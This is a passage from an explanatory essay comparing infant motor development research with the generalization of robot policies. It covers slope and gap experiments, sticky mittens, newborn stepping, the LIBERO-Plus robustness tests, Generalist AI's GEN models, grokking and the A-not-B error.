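The crawlers also adjusted more before starting down. On slopes 10° beyond their limit, they spent an average of 18 seconds at the top, compared with 5 seconds for the walkers. When infants in either group first felt the slope with a hand or foot, they refused it or slid down in 65% of cases, compared with 26% when they had not touched it. Touching may have informed the decision, or infants who were already wary may have been more likely to touch.

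Another 26 infants did not finish, mostly because they became fussy. Twenty of them were crawlers, so the crawlers who finished may have been an unusual group. Following the same infants over time avoids this problem.

### The same infants in two postures

In an earlier study, Adolph watched infants on slopes from their first weeks of crawling until after they had learned to walk. New crawlers went headfirst down slopes that were too steep for them. Over several weeks, they learned to crawl down the safe slopes and to slide down or avoid the others. When they began to walk, they made the same errors again. New walkers avoided a 36° slope when placed on their hands and knees, but stepped off moments later when placed on their feet. Their errors declined no faster in walking than they had in crawling.

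In *Specificity of Learning*, Adolph (2000) compared sitting and crawling in one session. At nine months, many infants have long been able to sit but are still new to crawling. Adolph put 19 of them at the edge of a gap 76 cm deep and encouraged them to lean across it for a toy. The gap ranged from 0 to 90 cm wide and had no safety glass. Adolph found the widest gap each infant could manage in each posture, then tested wider ones.

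| | Sitting | Crawling |
|---|---|---|
| Average experience | 104 days | 45 days |
| Average widest gap managed | 26.6 cm | 10.1 cm |
| Falls on gaps beyond the infant's limit | 19% of trials | 61% of trials |

When sitting, the infants avoided gaps about as often as they would have fallen, but when crawling, six of the 19 attempted every gap, including the widest. Adolph repeated the experiment with 17 other infants and a motorized platform, and eight fell into the 90 cm gap when crawling but not when sitting.

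These results are evidence against the idea that infants learn a general fear of heights, or a general rule that bodies need something underneath them. An infant who had learned either would have avoided the same gap in both postures. The infants explored the gap equally often in both postures, stretching an arm over it and then pulling the arm back, but they made poorer use of whatever they learned from this when crawling.

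Falling did not correct the infants either. When the experimenter presented the same gap again right after a fall, they tried to cross it 88% of the time. The children in the foam-pit experiment were also slow to learn from falls.

Infants show a similar pattern at sheer drops. *Decisions at the Brink* (Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph, 2016) describes an experiment by Kretch and Adolph with a drop that could be set anywhere from 0 to 90 cm. Experienced crawlers refused risky drops, while 12-month-old new walkers stepped over the 90 cm edge on half of their trials. Walkers of 18 months judged the drops accurately, so the younger walkers' errors come from inexperience rather than from walking itself.

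Kretch and Adolph had used toys, snacks and a cheering experimenter as well as the infants' mothers, so Karasik and her co-authors then tested 30 infants with only their mothers to encourage or discourage them. The new walkers, who had walked for 1.4 months on average, still fell from drops that were too high for them to walk down. The experienced infants followed their mothers' advice mainly when they could not tell whether a drop was safe.

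### Learning how to find a solution

Adolph (2008), in *Learning to Move*, attributes these results to what the psychologist Harry Harlow called "learning to learn", which Crowley and colleagues suspected in infants. Infants learn how to find out whether they will keep their balance, and how to look for another way down if they won't, rather than learning that slopes are dangerous or that 20° is too steep.

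A body can lean only so far before its muscles can't pull it back. Adolph argues that infants must learn where this limit is and what it feels like to approach it. A sitting body pivots at the hips, a crawling body at the wrists and a walking body at the ankles. Each posture also uses different muscles and changes both the infant's view of the ground and how the scene appears to move as the body sways. An infant who knows how far it can lean from the hips may therefore know very little about leaning from the wrists.

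Infants cope with a good deal of change within one posture. A comparison group without weekly practice on the laboratory slopes judged them about as well as infants who had that practice, so they must have learned from ordinary crawling and walking on safe floors. When experienced walkers wore shoulder packs filled with lead weights, the steepest slope they could manage fell by 4 or 5°. They adjusted by refusing slopes that they would walk down when the packs held feathers. Growth also shifts the limit from week to week, so a memorized list of safe angles would soon be out of date.

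Experienced infants also invent solutions. They go down steep slopes sitting, feet first or headfirst, and often use several methods in one session. In another experiment, infants had to cross narrow bridges with only a wobbly rubber handrail for support. Most found ways to use the rail, such as leaning back against its pull like a windsurfer, although the researchers had expected it to be useless.

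Even postures that look as similar as cruising and walking can require separate learning. Many infants cruise before they walk alone, stepping sideways while holding on to furniture. At this stage they judge gaps in a handrail accurately but step straight into a 90 cm gap in the floor. They appear to have learned how their arms hold them up but very little about the floor.

### Evidence that some learning does transfer

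Other researchers have found that crawling does prepare infants for the edges they meet as walkers. Some of the evidence comes from the visual cliff, a deep drop covered by a sheet of safety glass. In a 2005 study, Witherington and colleagues found that new walkers avoided the deep side more consistently than crawlers of the same age. This result is hard to interpret because the study counted a crossing only when all four limbs were on the glass, so an infant could put a hand or foot over the edge, be held up by the glass, and not be counted as crossing. An older visual-cliff study provides evidence against transfer, because crawling infants who avoided the drop on hands and knees crossed it moments later in a wheeled baby walker.

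In *The Effect of Specific Locomotor Experiences on Infants' Avoidance Behaviour*, Burnay, Cordovil and colleagues (2020) tested 58 crawlers and 44 walkers at a real 75 cm drop with no glass over it. A loose harness stopped any fall after 5 cm. Each infant had only one trial at the drop, and similar shares fell, 31% of crawlers and 36% of walkers. On average, walkers who fell had been walking as long as walkers who did not. Walkers who had crawled longer before starting to walk were more likely to avoid falling.

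If infants had to learn about drops again in each posture, walking experience should have mattered more than crawling experience. But the link with crawling was uncertain. When Burnay and colleagues adjusted for age, each extra month of crawling was associated with 1.46 times the odds of avoiding a fall, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.87 to 2.42, which includes 1, the value for no effect.

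*Experienced crawlers avoid real and water drop-offs, even when they are walking* (Burnay, Cordovil and colleagues, 2021) used a stronger design, following 25 infants over time. The infants avoided falling when they were experienced crawlers, and behaved no differently after about three weeks or five months of walking.

Differences in method probably explain part of the conflict. In Adolph's experiments, infants had dozens of trials of about 30 seconds each and began with easy slopes or gaps, while adults cheered them on. Burnay's infants had up to two and a half minutes at the edge and could take any position. All eight walkers who lay on their bellies to explore the drop avoided falling. They might have judged it from a posture they already knew, which would not require transfer to walking, but they might just as well have lain down because they had already seen the danger.

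The two sides also disagree about how fast infants learn. Burnay and colleagues propose that experienced crawlers only have to adjust what they know when they start to walk, and that they adjust faster the more they have crawled. Adolph found that infants learned no faster as walkers than they had as crawlers. Testing the same new walkers with both procedures would show how much of the disagreement comes from the method. Until then, it is reasonable to think that transfer between postures is limited and shows most when infants have time to explore.

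### Reaching with sticky mittens

The closest experiment on grasping alters infants' hands with the mittens from the study that compared acting with watching. The mittens have Velcro on the palms, so a toy with matching patches sticks when an infant swats at it. Infants of about three months, who can rarely grasp a toy, typically train with them for two weeks. Researchers then test whether the infants reach and grasp better without the mittens.

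Studies that trained infants with Velcro "sticky mittens" have had inconsistent results. *The sticky mittens paradigm* reports that two studies found an immediate improvement in reaching and grasping, one found an improvement only two months later, two found no effect and one found long-term benefits. *Assessing the Impact of Movement Consequences on the Development of Early Reaching* points out that infants in the comparison groups often did little reaching, so the benefit might come from practice at reaching rather than from the Velcro.

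*Learning to reach with "sticky" or "non-sticky" mittens* reports a study of 24 infants who could not yet reach. Some trained with sticky mittens and some with ordinary ones, and 13 other infants had no training. After 16 days, only the infants who had trained with ordinary mittens touched a toy while looking at it significantly more often than the untrained infants did.

The strongest test is *A Pre‐registered sticky mittens study* by van den Berg, Libertus and colleagues (2022), who published their plan before collecting data. They divided 96 Swedish three-month-olds into three groups of 32. One group used sticky mittens, another watched a parent move the toys and touch them to the infant's hand, and the third had no training. Motion sensors on the thumb and index finger recorded how the infants reached before and after a two-week period.

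All three groups improved by similar amounts. Overall, infants reached for the toy on 2.5 of eight trials at first and on 4.0 two weeks later. Sticky mittens did not make reaches smoother or help infants prepare their grip. The results were the same among infants who had trained for at least an hour in total. The study was large enough to detect a moderate effect but could have missed a small one.

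In *Learning from sticky mittens*, Needham (2021) answered the critics with data from a further study that might explain the conflicting results. The mittens could still improve how infants later explore objects, since van den Berg and colleagues have reported only on reaching and grasping during the two weeks of training. But the evidence that the mittens speed up reaching itself is now weak.

Adolph's account may explain this. A sticky hand only has to hit the toy, while a bare hand has to reach the right place and close at the right time. If infants learn to use a particular kind of hand, practicing with one that doesn't need to grip would teach them little about gripping. Or 90 minutes of training, the average in the Swedish study, may add too little to two weeks of ordinary arm movements to make a measurable difference.

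### Changing the scene for a robot

LIBERO is a set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm, such as picking up a bowl and putting it on a plate. Researchers have used it since 2023 to compare policies. The best vision-language-action models now succeed almost every time, but the standard tests look much like the demonstrations the models trained on.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed one aspect of these tests at a time and measured how often ten models from 2024 and 2025 succeeded. Newer models may do better. The table shows the average success rate of all ten and the individual results for two of them, OpenVLA-OFT and π0. Four of the ten are versions of OpenVLA, so that family has a large weight in the average.

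| What changed | How it changed | Average | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Standard LIBERO test | 91% | 97% | 94% |
| External camera | Moved up to twice as far away, moved around the scene, or turned by 2 to 10° | 28% | 60% | 16% |
| Arm's starting pose | Random shifts in the joint angles | 31% | 37% | 7% |
| Image quality | Blur and other distortions | 51% | 77% | 79% |
| Lighting | New colour, direction, highlights or shadows | 61% | 86% | 80% |
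| Layout | Extra objects, or the target object moved | 61% | 77% | 70% |
| Wording | Longer, indirect or more complicated instructions | 65% | 82% | 61% |
| Background | New textures on walls, floor or table | 68% | 92% | 79% |

Changes to the camera and the starting pose reduced performance by far the most. The smaller losses from rewording instructions and changing the layout are misleading. Rewording has little effect on a model that largely ignores instructions, and the layout figure combines different kinds of change. Several models coped well with extra objects but badly when the target itself moved.

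Fei and colleagues also found that making two changes at once hurt OpenVLA-OFT's performance more than the separate effects would have predicted. A robot in a new kitchen would probably face several of these changes together.

### Failures of perception and of movement

Moving the external camera does not change where the bowl and the plate are, so the same arm movements would still work. A policy that fails after this change has therefore failed to get the right information from its images. The same applies to changes in lighting, background and image quality.

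A second camera on the robot's wrist reduces this problem because its view doesn't change when the external camera moves. OpenVLA-OFT, which has a wrist camera, succeeded in 60% of tests with a changed external view, while a version without one succeeded in 17%. In another test, researchers replaced the external camera's picture with a black image, and three models with wrist cameras still succeeded between 43% and 67% of the time. When both pictures were black, success fell almost to zero, so these models were not simply replaying a memorized movement.

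A new starting pose requires a different movement because the hand has to travel farther or approach from another side. The wrist camera did not help here, and OpenVLA-OFT did slightly worse with it (37%) than without it (44%).

Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 successful attempts in varied scenes. Its success rate rose from 56% to 93% with a changed camera, but only from 22% to 30% with a changed starting pose. A new camera angle requires a policy to link a new picture to a movement it already knows, while a new starting pose also requires it to produce a new movement, which may take much more practice.

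The starting-pose test also changes the policy's inputs. The arm appears in a different place in the external camera's image, the wrist camera captures the table from an unfamiliar angle, and the joint readings may also be unfamiliar. Some of these failures could therefore be failures of perception rather than movement.

If a policy fails when the arm starts in an unfamiliar pose, engineers can move the arm to its usual pose before the policy takes over. That does not help if the arm drifts into an unfamiliar pose during the task, which tends to happen once a policy trained by imitation makes a small error.

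### Moving a skill to another robot

Researchers have to give a policy a different body, not just a new starting pose, to test whether robots depend on their bodies as infants seem to. Ai, Dai and colleagues did this for walking in *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025). They generated about 1,000 simulated robots with two, four or six legs, trained policies on different numbers of them and tested the policies on robots left out of training. Policies trained on more bodies did better on new ones. Adding bodies also helped more than adding practice on a few fixed bodies, and the best policy could control two real robots without further training.

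There is similar evidence for handling objects. In 2026 the company Physical Intelligence reported that its π0.7 model could fold clothes with robot arms for which it had no folding demonstrations. The model must have learned about folding from other data, most likely from other robots. Transferring this skill to new arms is harder than adjusting to a longer leg or a heavier arm, because folding requires two hands to work together on something that keeps changing shape.

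Most companies still collect examples on their own robots. According to Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026), the company's partners usually record demonstrations, train the model on them, test it on the robot and use its failures to decide what to record next. One company spent four days doing this to teach its two-armed robot to smooth the rough edges of small parts. Because these companies usually have new tasks as well as new robots, their experience does not show how much of the extra training is due to the new body.

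### How well the infant findings predict robot failures

If robots learned as Adolph thinks infants do, a well-trained policy would fail when the robot's body or way of moving changed, but would still work after other changes. The results support only part of this prediction.

| Change | Prediction from infants | Result in robots | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New lighting or background | Skill survives | OpenVLA-OFT and π0 lost 5 to 16 percentage points | Mostly right |
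| New camera position | Unclear | Average success fell from 91% to 28% | No score |
| New starting pose, same arm | Skill survives | Average success fell from 91% to 31% | Wrong |
| New body | Skill fails | Skills transferred after training on many bodies or robots | Wrong for these policies |

The prediction about the camera is unclear because an infant's viewpoint and way of moving change together. An infant who stands up sees the ground from higher up and has to balance differently, and the slope experiments cannot separate these two changes. Robot experiments can change the viewpoint alone, and they show that this is enough to ruin a skill. Researchers could look for the same effect in infants by changing what they see as they crawl, for instance with prism glasses.

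The prediction about new bodies was also already the least secure, because Burnay and colleagues dispute that infants start again when they begin to walk. Infants may lack the kind of practice that helped the robots, since a policy can train on a thousand bodies. An infant has one body and learns a handful of postures, mostly one after another.

More of the evidence fits the pattern from the studies of varied practice, in which learners cope with the kinds of change that their practice has included. Infants grow and carry things while they learn to walk, so a weighted shoulder pack is not entirely new to them, but crawling never gives them practice at balancing over their ankles. Similarly, policies trained on a task from only one camera position failed when the camera moved, and further training with varied scenes largely solved the problem.

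Lack of variety explains the failures from new starting poses less easily, because success stayed at 30% after the varied training. Infants constantly reach from new positions, so their practice may include far more variety in starting pose than the robot's did. Engineers could test this explanation by training one policy with many more starting poses and another with the same number of extra demonstrations from the usual pose. If the first policy did no better than the second from new poses, lack of variety could not be the main explanation.

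## Why new abilities seem to appear suddenly

Researchers who compare new and experienced walkers usually count an infant's experience from the day it began to walk, as if the skill arrived all at once. Similarly, companies that train robots tend to announce new abilities when they release a new model. An ability can seem sudden because people tested for it too rarely or gave no credit for partial success. It can also really be sudden, if one slow component, such as strength, has just caught up with everything else the behaviour needs.

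### Daily records of infant skills

In *What Is the Shape of Developmental Change?*, Adolph, Robinson and colleagues (2008) measured how much the interval between observations affects how development appears. At the end of each day, parents in 11 families marked on a checklist which of 32 skills, such as sitting, crawling and standing, they had seen. Each skill had a strict definition. Standing, for example, meant balancing upright for at least three seconds without holding on.

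Of 261 usable records, each covering one skill in one infant, only 16% showed a single change from days without the skill to days with it. The other 84% went back and forth, with 13 changes on average and as many as 72. For example, one infant stood every day after standing for the first time, but another changed 21 times between days with standing and days without it over several weeks.

The researchers then deleted days from the records to simulate less frequent visits, and filled each gap with the last result before it. Suppose an infant stands on days 10, 13, 14, 19 and 22, and on every day from day 26. A researcher who visits only on days 1 and 31 records one change, from not standing to standing, while a daily record contains nine changes between the two.

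| Interval between observations | Average number of changes recorded | Fluctuating records that looked like a single change |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 11.7 | None |
| One week | 2.5 | 51% |
| One month | 1.2 | 91% |

Infrequent visits also give the wrong starting date. To date a skill that comes and goes, the researchers used a running total that rises on days when the infant shows the skill and fades on other days:

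A(today) = E + 0.8 × A(yesterday)

E is 1 if the infant showed the skill that day and 0 if not. With daily success the total approaches 5, and the skill counted as established when the total passed 3.75, or 75% of that limit. Starting from zero, this takes seven successful days in a row. A computer program then traced the total back to the day it began to rise and used that day as the skill's starting date. With monthly observations, the date was wrong by 15 days on average and by 109 in the worst case. Such errors would matter in the experiments on slopes, where the new walkers had been walking for only 1.3 months on average.

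Any mistakes parents made probably did not create the fluctuations. A parent who saw an infant stand on Monday is more likely to wrongly tick the box on Tuesday than to wrongly leave it empty, and that error would hide changes. In a separate study with 95 less specialized parents, home visits agreed with a similar diary on 11 of 12 measures. The percentages come from a few highly educated families, eight of which included a professor or doctoral student in psychology or anthropology, so the figures may differ in other families.

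Adolph and colleagues think that infants fluctuate because they practise close to the limit of their ability. If an infant's longest balance varies between two and four seconds from day to day, the infant will pass the three-second test on some days and fail on others, even if its balance is steadily improving. Small changes in conditions could make the difference between passing and failing. In their later review of walking, Adolph and colleagues note that infants walk worse in a diaper than naked.

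Infrequent measurement can make a fluctuating skill seem to appear in one sudden step, but it can also make sudden growth in quantities such as height look steady. When researchers measure infants every day, they find bursts of growth separated by days or weeks without any. Measuring every few months hides these bursts and produces the smooth curves on standard growth charts.

### Scores that need every step to succeed

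Pass-or-fail scoring can create an apparent jump in ability even if researchers measure often. Suppose that packing a phone takes ten steps and one failed step ruins the attempt. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds with probability p¹⁰.

| Success at each step | Success at the whole task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
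| 99% | 90% |

From the first row to the last, the success rate rises by 19 percentage points for each step and by nearly 80 for the whole task. Someone who counts only finished phones would see the robot go from almost useless to fairly reliable, and might wrongly assume there had been a breakthrough.

Grasping also combines several skills. An infant has to lift an arm, aim it, open the hand and close it at the right moment, and an infant who can do only three of these gets no credit on a test that counts only held toys. Adolph and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Wimmers and others that found infants change suddenly from reaching without grasping to grasping as they reach. Separate scores for aiming, opening and closing would show whether any of these skills also changed suddenly.

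In practice, steps are rarely independent, and a robot may get a second chance. Suppose it learns to notice a failed step and repeat it once, and each attempt succeeds with probability p. The step then succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)². If p is 90%, this is 99%, and success at a ten-step task rises from 35% to 90%. The jump reflects a real new ability to recover from failure, although each grasp is no better than before. Something similar may have helped GEN-1. Generalist AI describes it putting down a washer that it no longer held properly and grasping it again.

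### When the slowest component catches up

The psychologist Esther Thelen explained many new infant movements with dynamic systems theory, which describes how systems with many interacting parts settle into patterns and switch between them. On this account, infants step when muscle strength, body weight, balance, motivation and the surface underfoot together make it possible, and the brain does not store a complete program for stepping.

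*Dynamic Systems Theories*, a handbook chapter by Thelen and Linda Smith, uses the example of a person walking up a hill that gradually gets steeper. At some angle, the person can no longer walk and abruptly switches to climbing on all fours. Thelen and Smith call the slope a control parameter, meaning a condition whose gradual change can push a system from one pattern into another.

Newborn stepping is the best-known case in infants. If an adult holds a newborn upright with its feet on a surface, the newborn makes alternating steps. Infants usually stop doing this within three months. The traditional explanation was that the maturing brain suppresses the reflex, as it seems to do with the grasp reflex. But infants who no longer step when upright still kick when lying on their backs, and their joints and muscles work in much the same way in both movements. If the traditional explanation were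 right, the brain would have to suppress the movement only when the infant is upright.

Thelen proposed instead that the legs become too heavy. Infants put on fat faster than muscle in the first weeks, and lifting a leg takes more strength when upright than when lying down. An infant can therefore step only while the ratio

muscle strength ÷ weight of the leg

stays above the value that upright stepping requires. The ratio falls gradually, and the steps stop when it gets too low. Kicking on the back can continue because it requires less strength.

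*Moving Toward a Grand Theory of Development* (Spencer, Clearfield and colleagues, 2006) describes three tests of this idea that Thelen and two colleagues published in 1984. The infants who gained weight fastest were the first to stop stepping. Infants also stepped less when the researchers attached small weights to their legs, about as heavy as the weight they would gain in the next month. When the researchers held older infants, whose stepping had begun to fade, upright in water, the infants immediately stepped more. A few moments in water cannot mature a brain or teach a new movement, so these infants must still have had the ability to step.

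Infants also step on a moving treadmill at ages when they do not step elsewhere. Thelen and Beverly Ulrich tested infants on a treadmill every month for 7 to 10 months. The infants took few steps at first and then distinctly more. This increase typically came by three months of age, though the timing differed for each infant. Monthly testing may make the increase look more abrupt than it was. Adolph and colleagues list the study among several admired ones whose weekly or monthly observations were probably too far apart to show fluctuations.

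### Doubts about heavy legs

Later experiments cast doubt on the explanation that infants stop stepping because their legs become too heavy, though not on the ability itself. *Why Does Infant Stepping Disappear* (Barbu‐Roth, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) reports two experiments, each with 22 two-month-olds. The infants stepped more when an adult held them in the air than when their feet touched a surface. Legs too heavy to lift from the surface should also have been too heavy to lift in the air.

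These two-month-olds' legs often folded when their feet touched down, so weight might still limit stepping by overloading the standing leg rather than the lifting one. The water experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because water supports the whole body as well as the moving leg.

Anderson, Kobayashi and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of Support Surface and Optic Flow on Step-Like Movements*, tested 18 infants aged 6 to 13 months, holding them with their feet either on the floor or 5 cm above it. The nine who could not yet crawl stepped more in the air than on the floor, while the nine crawlers stepped equally often in both positions. Buckling legs cannot explain this result, because all but one of the non-crawlers could support their own weight when the experimenter helped them balance. The non-crawlers pushed both legs stiffly against the floor, which may have kept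 them from lifting either one.

Practice also matters. *Stimulating the motor development of very premature infants* describes the legs as becoming too hard to lift in infants who have not practised stepping. There is strong evidence that infants can still alternate their legs after they seem to have stopped stepping, but weaker evidence about what prevents them from stepping, and the answer may change with age. *Dynamic Systems Theories* suggests that the weight and composition of the legs matter most at two months, whereas balance may be the critical factor when infants begin to walk at about twelve months.

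### Four infants' first reaches

The slowest component can also differ between infants of the same age. Thelen and colleagues observed four infants every week, two vigorous and two quiet, who first reached for a toy between 12 and 22 weeks of age. Spencer and colleagues describe one vigorous infant and one quiet infant.

Gabriel, who first reached at 15 weeks, flapped both arms up and down whether or not he could see a toy. When a toy came close, he turned a flap into a swipe and occasionally hit it. His arm moved so fast that its momentum threw it off course. Over the next three weeks his reaches became slower and straighter.

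Hannah first reached at 20 weeks. She stared at the toy, then moved her arm forward. Her hand moved at little more than a third of Gabriel's speed and took a fairly direct path, so her first reach looked more mature than his. But a few weeks later she became more active, and her reaches began to zigzag as his had.

A milestone chart would record the same achievement for both infants, five weeks apart. Gabriel had plenty of force but lacked control over it, while Hannah could control slow movements but had not yet learned to use more force. Extra strength might have helped Hannah reach sooner without helping Gabriel. Weekly visits were frequent enough to show this difference, but not whether either infant reached one day and failed the next.

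### GEN-0 and GEN-1

Generalist AI reported a "phase transition" in GEN-0, its model from November 2025. The company trained versions with 1, 6 and 7 billion parameters and measured how well each predicted the next movement in a long task left out of training. The smallest version soon stopped improving, even with more training. The two larger ones kept improving, and the largest did best.

All-or-nothing scoring cannot explain this result, because prediction error can shrink by any amount. Size could be the limiting component, if the smallest network had no capacity left to learn from more data. But the company reported no version between 1 and 6 billion parameters, so its comparison has the same weakness as monthly visits to an infant. A version with 3 billion parameters might have stalled a little later than the smallest one, and one with 4 billion later still. The results are good evidence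 that 1 billion parameters were too few for this training, but they only weakly support a sudden transition at any particular size.

GEN-0 improved smoothly with more data. Its prediction error followed the power law L(D) = (D_c / D)^α, so each doubling of the data D multiplied the error by 2^(−α). If α were 0.1, the error would fall by about 7% with each doubling, and progress would never suddenly speed up.

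Smooth progress of this kind can still produce a sudden jump in the number of tasks completed. Suppose a gripper has to land within 5 mm of its target ten times in a row, and its errors along one direction follow a bell curve centred on the target. The spread of the errors halves from each row of the table to the next, as it would under a power law if the data grew by the same factor each time.

| Standard deviation of the error | One placement succeeds | Ten in a row succeed |
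|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 38% | Less than 0.01% |
| 5 mm | 68% | 2% |
| 2.5 mm | 95% | 63% |
| 1.25 mm | 99.99% | 99.9% |

The first column shows that the robot improved at the same rate all along. If you look only at the last column, it seems to learn almost nothing at first and then suddenly learn the task.

GEN-1, which followed in April 2026, produced a larger jump in finished tasks. Generalist AI tested it on three tasks against GEN-0 and a version of GEN-0 that had no pretraining on recorded human work.

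| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum cleaner | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

Generalist AI calls GEN-1 a step change. These figures compare finished models released five months apart, so they don't show how the improvement happened between releases. The company also gave GEN-1 more data and computing power, used new training methods that included reinforcement learning, and changed how the model runs on the robot. Any one of these changes might have removed a limit, or all of them might have contributed a little.

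All-or-nothing scoring probably exaggerates the first part of the improvement. If each task consisted of ten equally difficult, independent steps, averages of 19%, 64% and 99% would correspond to success rates of about 85%, 96% and 99.9% at each step. But the improvement from GEN-0 to GEN-1 would still be large when measured per step, with GEN-0 failing about one step in 23 and GEN-1 about one in 1,000.

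### Learning a task from one demonstration

GEN-1.5, which the company announced in August 2026, can attempt a new task after a single demonstration. An operator puts a 3- to 12-second recording of the task into the 30 seconds of recent experience that the model takes as input. The model then controls the robot using the recording as an example, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning.

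Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports an average success rate of 59% on ten short tasks without further training. The tasks included opening jars, handling zippers and taking money out of a wallet. When the company trained the model further on five minutes of demonstrations for each task, success rose to 83% after only ten updates, which changed the weights by less than 0.15%. The company did not train the model specifically for in-context learning, and compares the process to reminding the model of something it nearly knows.

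The company describes GEN-1.5's ability to learn new tasks without any updates as emergent, but the report gives little reason to think that it appeared suddenly. The model trained for more than eight months, and its prediction error fell throughout. During that time, engineers found it could learn new tasks with hundreds of updates, then tens, then one. They tried zero updates only after that, so the ability may have been growing for months before they first tested for it.

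### Was the ability already there?

The in-context results are the best evidence that GEN-1.5 already had much of the ability. Its weights stay the same, so its behavior must come from its earlier training and the demonstration. It can handle objects in new positions and recover from mistakes, so it isn't just replaying the demonstration. When Generalist gave it one recording of somebody unzipping a pouch and another of somebody taking money out, it did both in sequence, adding the movements in between that neither recording contained. Testing the same tasks with no demonstration, or with a demonstration of a different task, would show how much the recording contributes.

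The tiny change in the weights is weaker evidence, because ten small updates cannot move the weights far, whatever the model learns from them, and a small change to a large network can alter its behaviour a great deal. Some of the rise in success rate from 59% to 83% may also come from additional examples rather than from training itself, since the updated model learned from about 50 demonstrations of each task, while the in-context test supplied one.

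The model's behavior after a little training is more informative. Engineers trained it on five minutes of demonstrations of sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush. When they gave it a dustpan instead, it sometimes scooped up the block and tipped it into the bowl. The company found no such use of a dustpan in the pretraining data. The model improvised like this more often when it had received fewer training updates, which suggests that the ability came from pretraining and that further training on one task partly hid it.

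As with the infants who stepped in water, a change in conditions brought out a behaviour within moments. But the water only reduced the load on the infants' bodies and gave them no information about how to step, whereas a demonstration shows GEN-1.5 the task and one way to do it. The infants' stepping was already complete, while GEN-1.5 seems to have had most of what it needed and got the rest from the demonstration.

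### Grokking

An older finding from machine learning looks like a clearer case of sudden ability. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained small networks on arithmetic that wraps round like the hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 makes 2. They gave each network some of the sums with their answers and tested it on the rest. In one experiment, the network got nearly all the training sums right after fewer than 1,000 updates, but it took almost a million to do as well on new ones. The researchers called this late change from memorizing to generalizing "grokking".

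The graphs make the change look more abrupt than it was because they plot training on a logarithmic scale, where the stretch from 100,000 to a million updates is only as wide as the stretch from 100 to 1,000. The network began to improve on new sums at around 100,000 updates, so the apparent leap took up most of its training.

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found a further explanation by looking inside a network that had learned to add in this way. The network had gradually built up a general method while it still relied on memorized answers. Its training also favoured small weights, and this preference eventually eliminated the memorized answers. Accuracy on new sums then rose quickly, after most of the learning had already taken place.

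GEN-1.5's prediction error shows no sign of grokking. During grokking, a network does badly on examples left out of training long after it has mastered the ones it trained on. GEN-1.5 improved steadily on recordings left out of its training. Individual skills could still have changed abruptly, since the average error over many skills can fall smoothly if each skill changes at a different time.

### How to tell the causes apart

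Engineers can save a checkpoint, a copy of a model's weights, as often as they like during training. They can later test every checkpoint in ways nobody had thought of when it was saved, whereas researchers can't go back and test an infant at an earlier age. Adolph and colleagues point out that researchers can thin out a dense record afterwards but cannot fill in a sparse one. Generalist could run its one-demonstration test on checkpoints from all eight months of GEN-1.5's training. If success rose gradually over those months, the ability only seemed sudden because the company first tested for it late.

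Each checkpoint must also be tested with enough attempts. If a robot's true success rate is 50%, a test of 20 attempts will typically be off by about 11 percentage points, so the robot could appear to gain and lose a skill by chance. With 400 attempts, the typical error is 2.5 points.

Scoring each step separately would show whether one step causes most of the failures. Suppose two robots each complete a ten-step task about 18% of the time. One succeeds at every step 84% of the time, while the other succeeds 99% of the time at nine steps and 20% at the tenth. If engineers raise the first robot's success at one step to 99%, it completes the task only 21% of the time. If they do the same for the second robot's weak step, it completes the task 90% of the time. For grasping, the separate scores could record whether the gripper reached the object, lined up with it, closed on it and held on.

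A more direct test is to remove the suspected limit and see whether the behaviour appears at once. Infants who cannot yet walk stand unsupported for longer when researchers take 20% or 40% of their weight off their legs, so strength or balance must have been limiting them. For a robot that rarely picks up a cup, engineers could start each attempt with the gripper already beside the cup. If the robot then succeeded without further training, it could already grasp the cup, and reaching was the limit. The company could test the limit in GEN-0 by training versions with 2, 3, 4 and 5 billion parameters on the same data. It could also change the smallest version's training settings. If that version began to improve again, its size was not what had stopped it.

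Variability can also reveal a real reorganization. *Dynamic Systems Theories* describes experiments by Scott Kelso and colleagues in which people moved their two index fingers in alternation, faster and faster. At some speed, most of them switched to moving both fingers together. Just before the switch, their timing became much more variable, and they took longer to recover when something tugged at a finger. After the switch, their timing was steady again.

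The parents' diaries cannot show whether infants go through such a phase, because entries that alternate between yes and no could come from a skill losing and regaining stability or from one improving steadily past the threshold for a yes. A diary of how many seconds an infant stood on each attempt could distinguish these explanations. If balance improves steadily, the times should get longer without suddenly varying more. If the infant's way of standing reorganizes, the times should vary more just before the change and less after it. Engineers could look for the same pattern in a robot by nudging its arm during a reach at successive training checkpoints and timing how long the arm takes to get back on course.

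## Reaching for the place where the object used to be

Once infants can reach reliably, they begin to make the A-not-B error, which younger infants seem to avoid. After finding a toy several times at place A, they watch somebody hide it at place B and still reach for A. This is the best-known case of perseveration, which means repeating an action that no longer fits the situation. Robot policies can fail in a similar way. When researchers move an object from its training position, the gripper often goes to the old place, even though the object is in plain view.

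### The A-not-B experiment

Piaget devised the task to find out when infants understand that an object exists independently of what they do to it. It usually runs as follows:

1. The infant sits at a table, facing a box with two lids a short distance apart.
2. The experimenter hides a toy under the lid at A while the infant watches, waits three to five seconds and then pushes the box within reach.
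3. The infant usually lifts the correct lid and finds the toy. The experimenter repeats this several times.
4. The experimenter hides the toy at B, again in full view, waits as long as before and pushes the box forward.

Infants of 8 to 10 months typically reach back to A, as Smith and Gasser describe, while those older than 12 months search correctly. Between these ages, the result depends on how long the infant has to wait before reaching. Adele Diamond, who also ran the transparent-box experiment, followed infants through these months and reported in 1985 that the wait needed to produce the error grew by about 2 seconds a month, from under 2 seconds at 7.5 months to over 10 seconds at 12 months.

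Piaget explained this by arguing that infants of this age have an incomplete idea of the object, and treat the toy as something that appears when they reach to A rather than as a thing with its own location.

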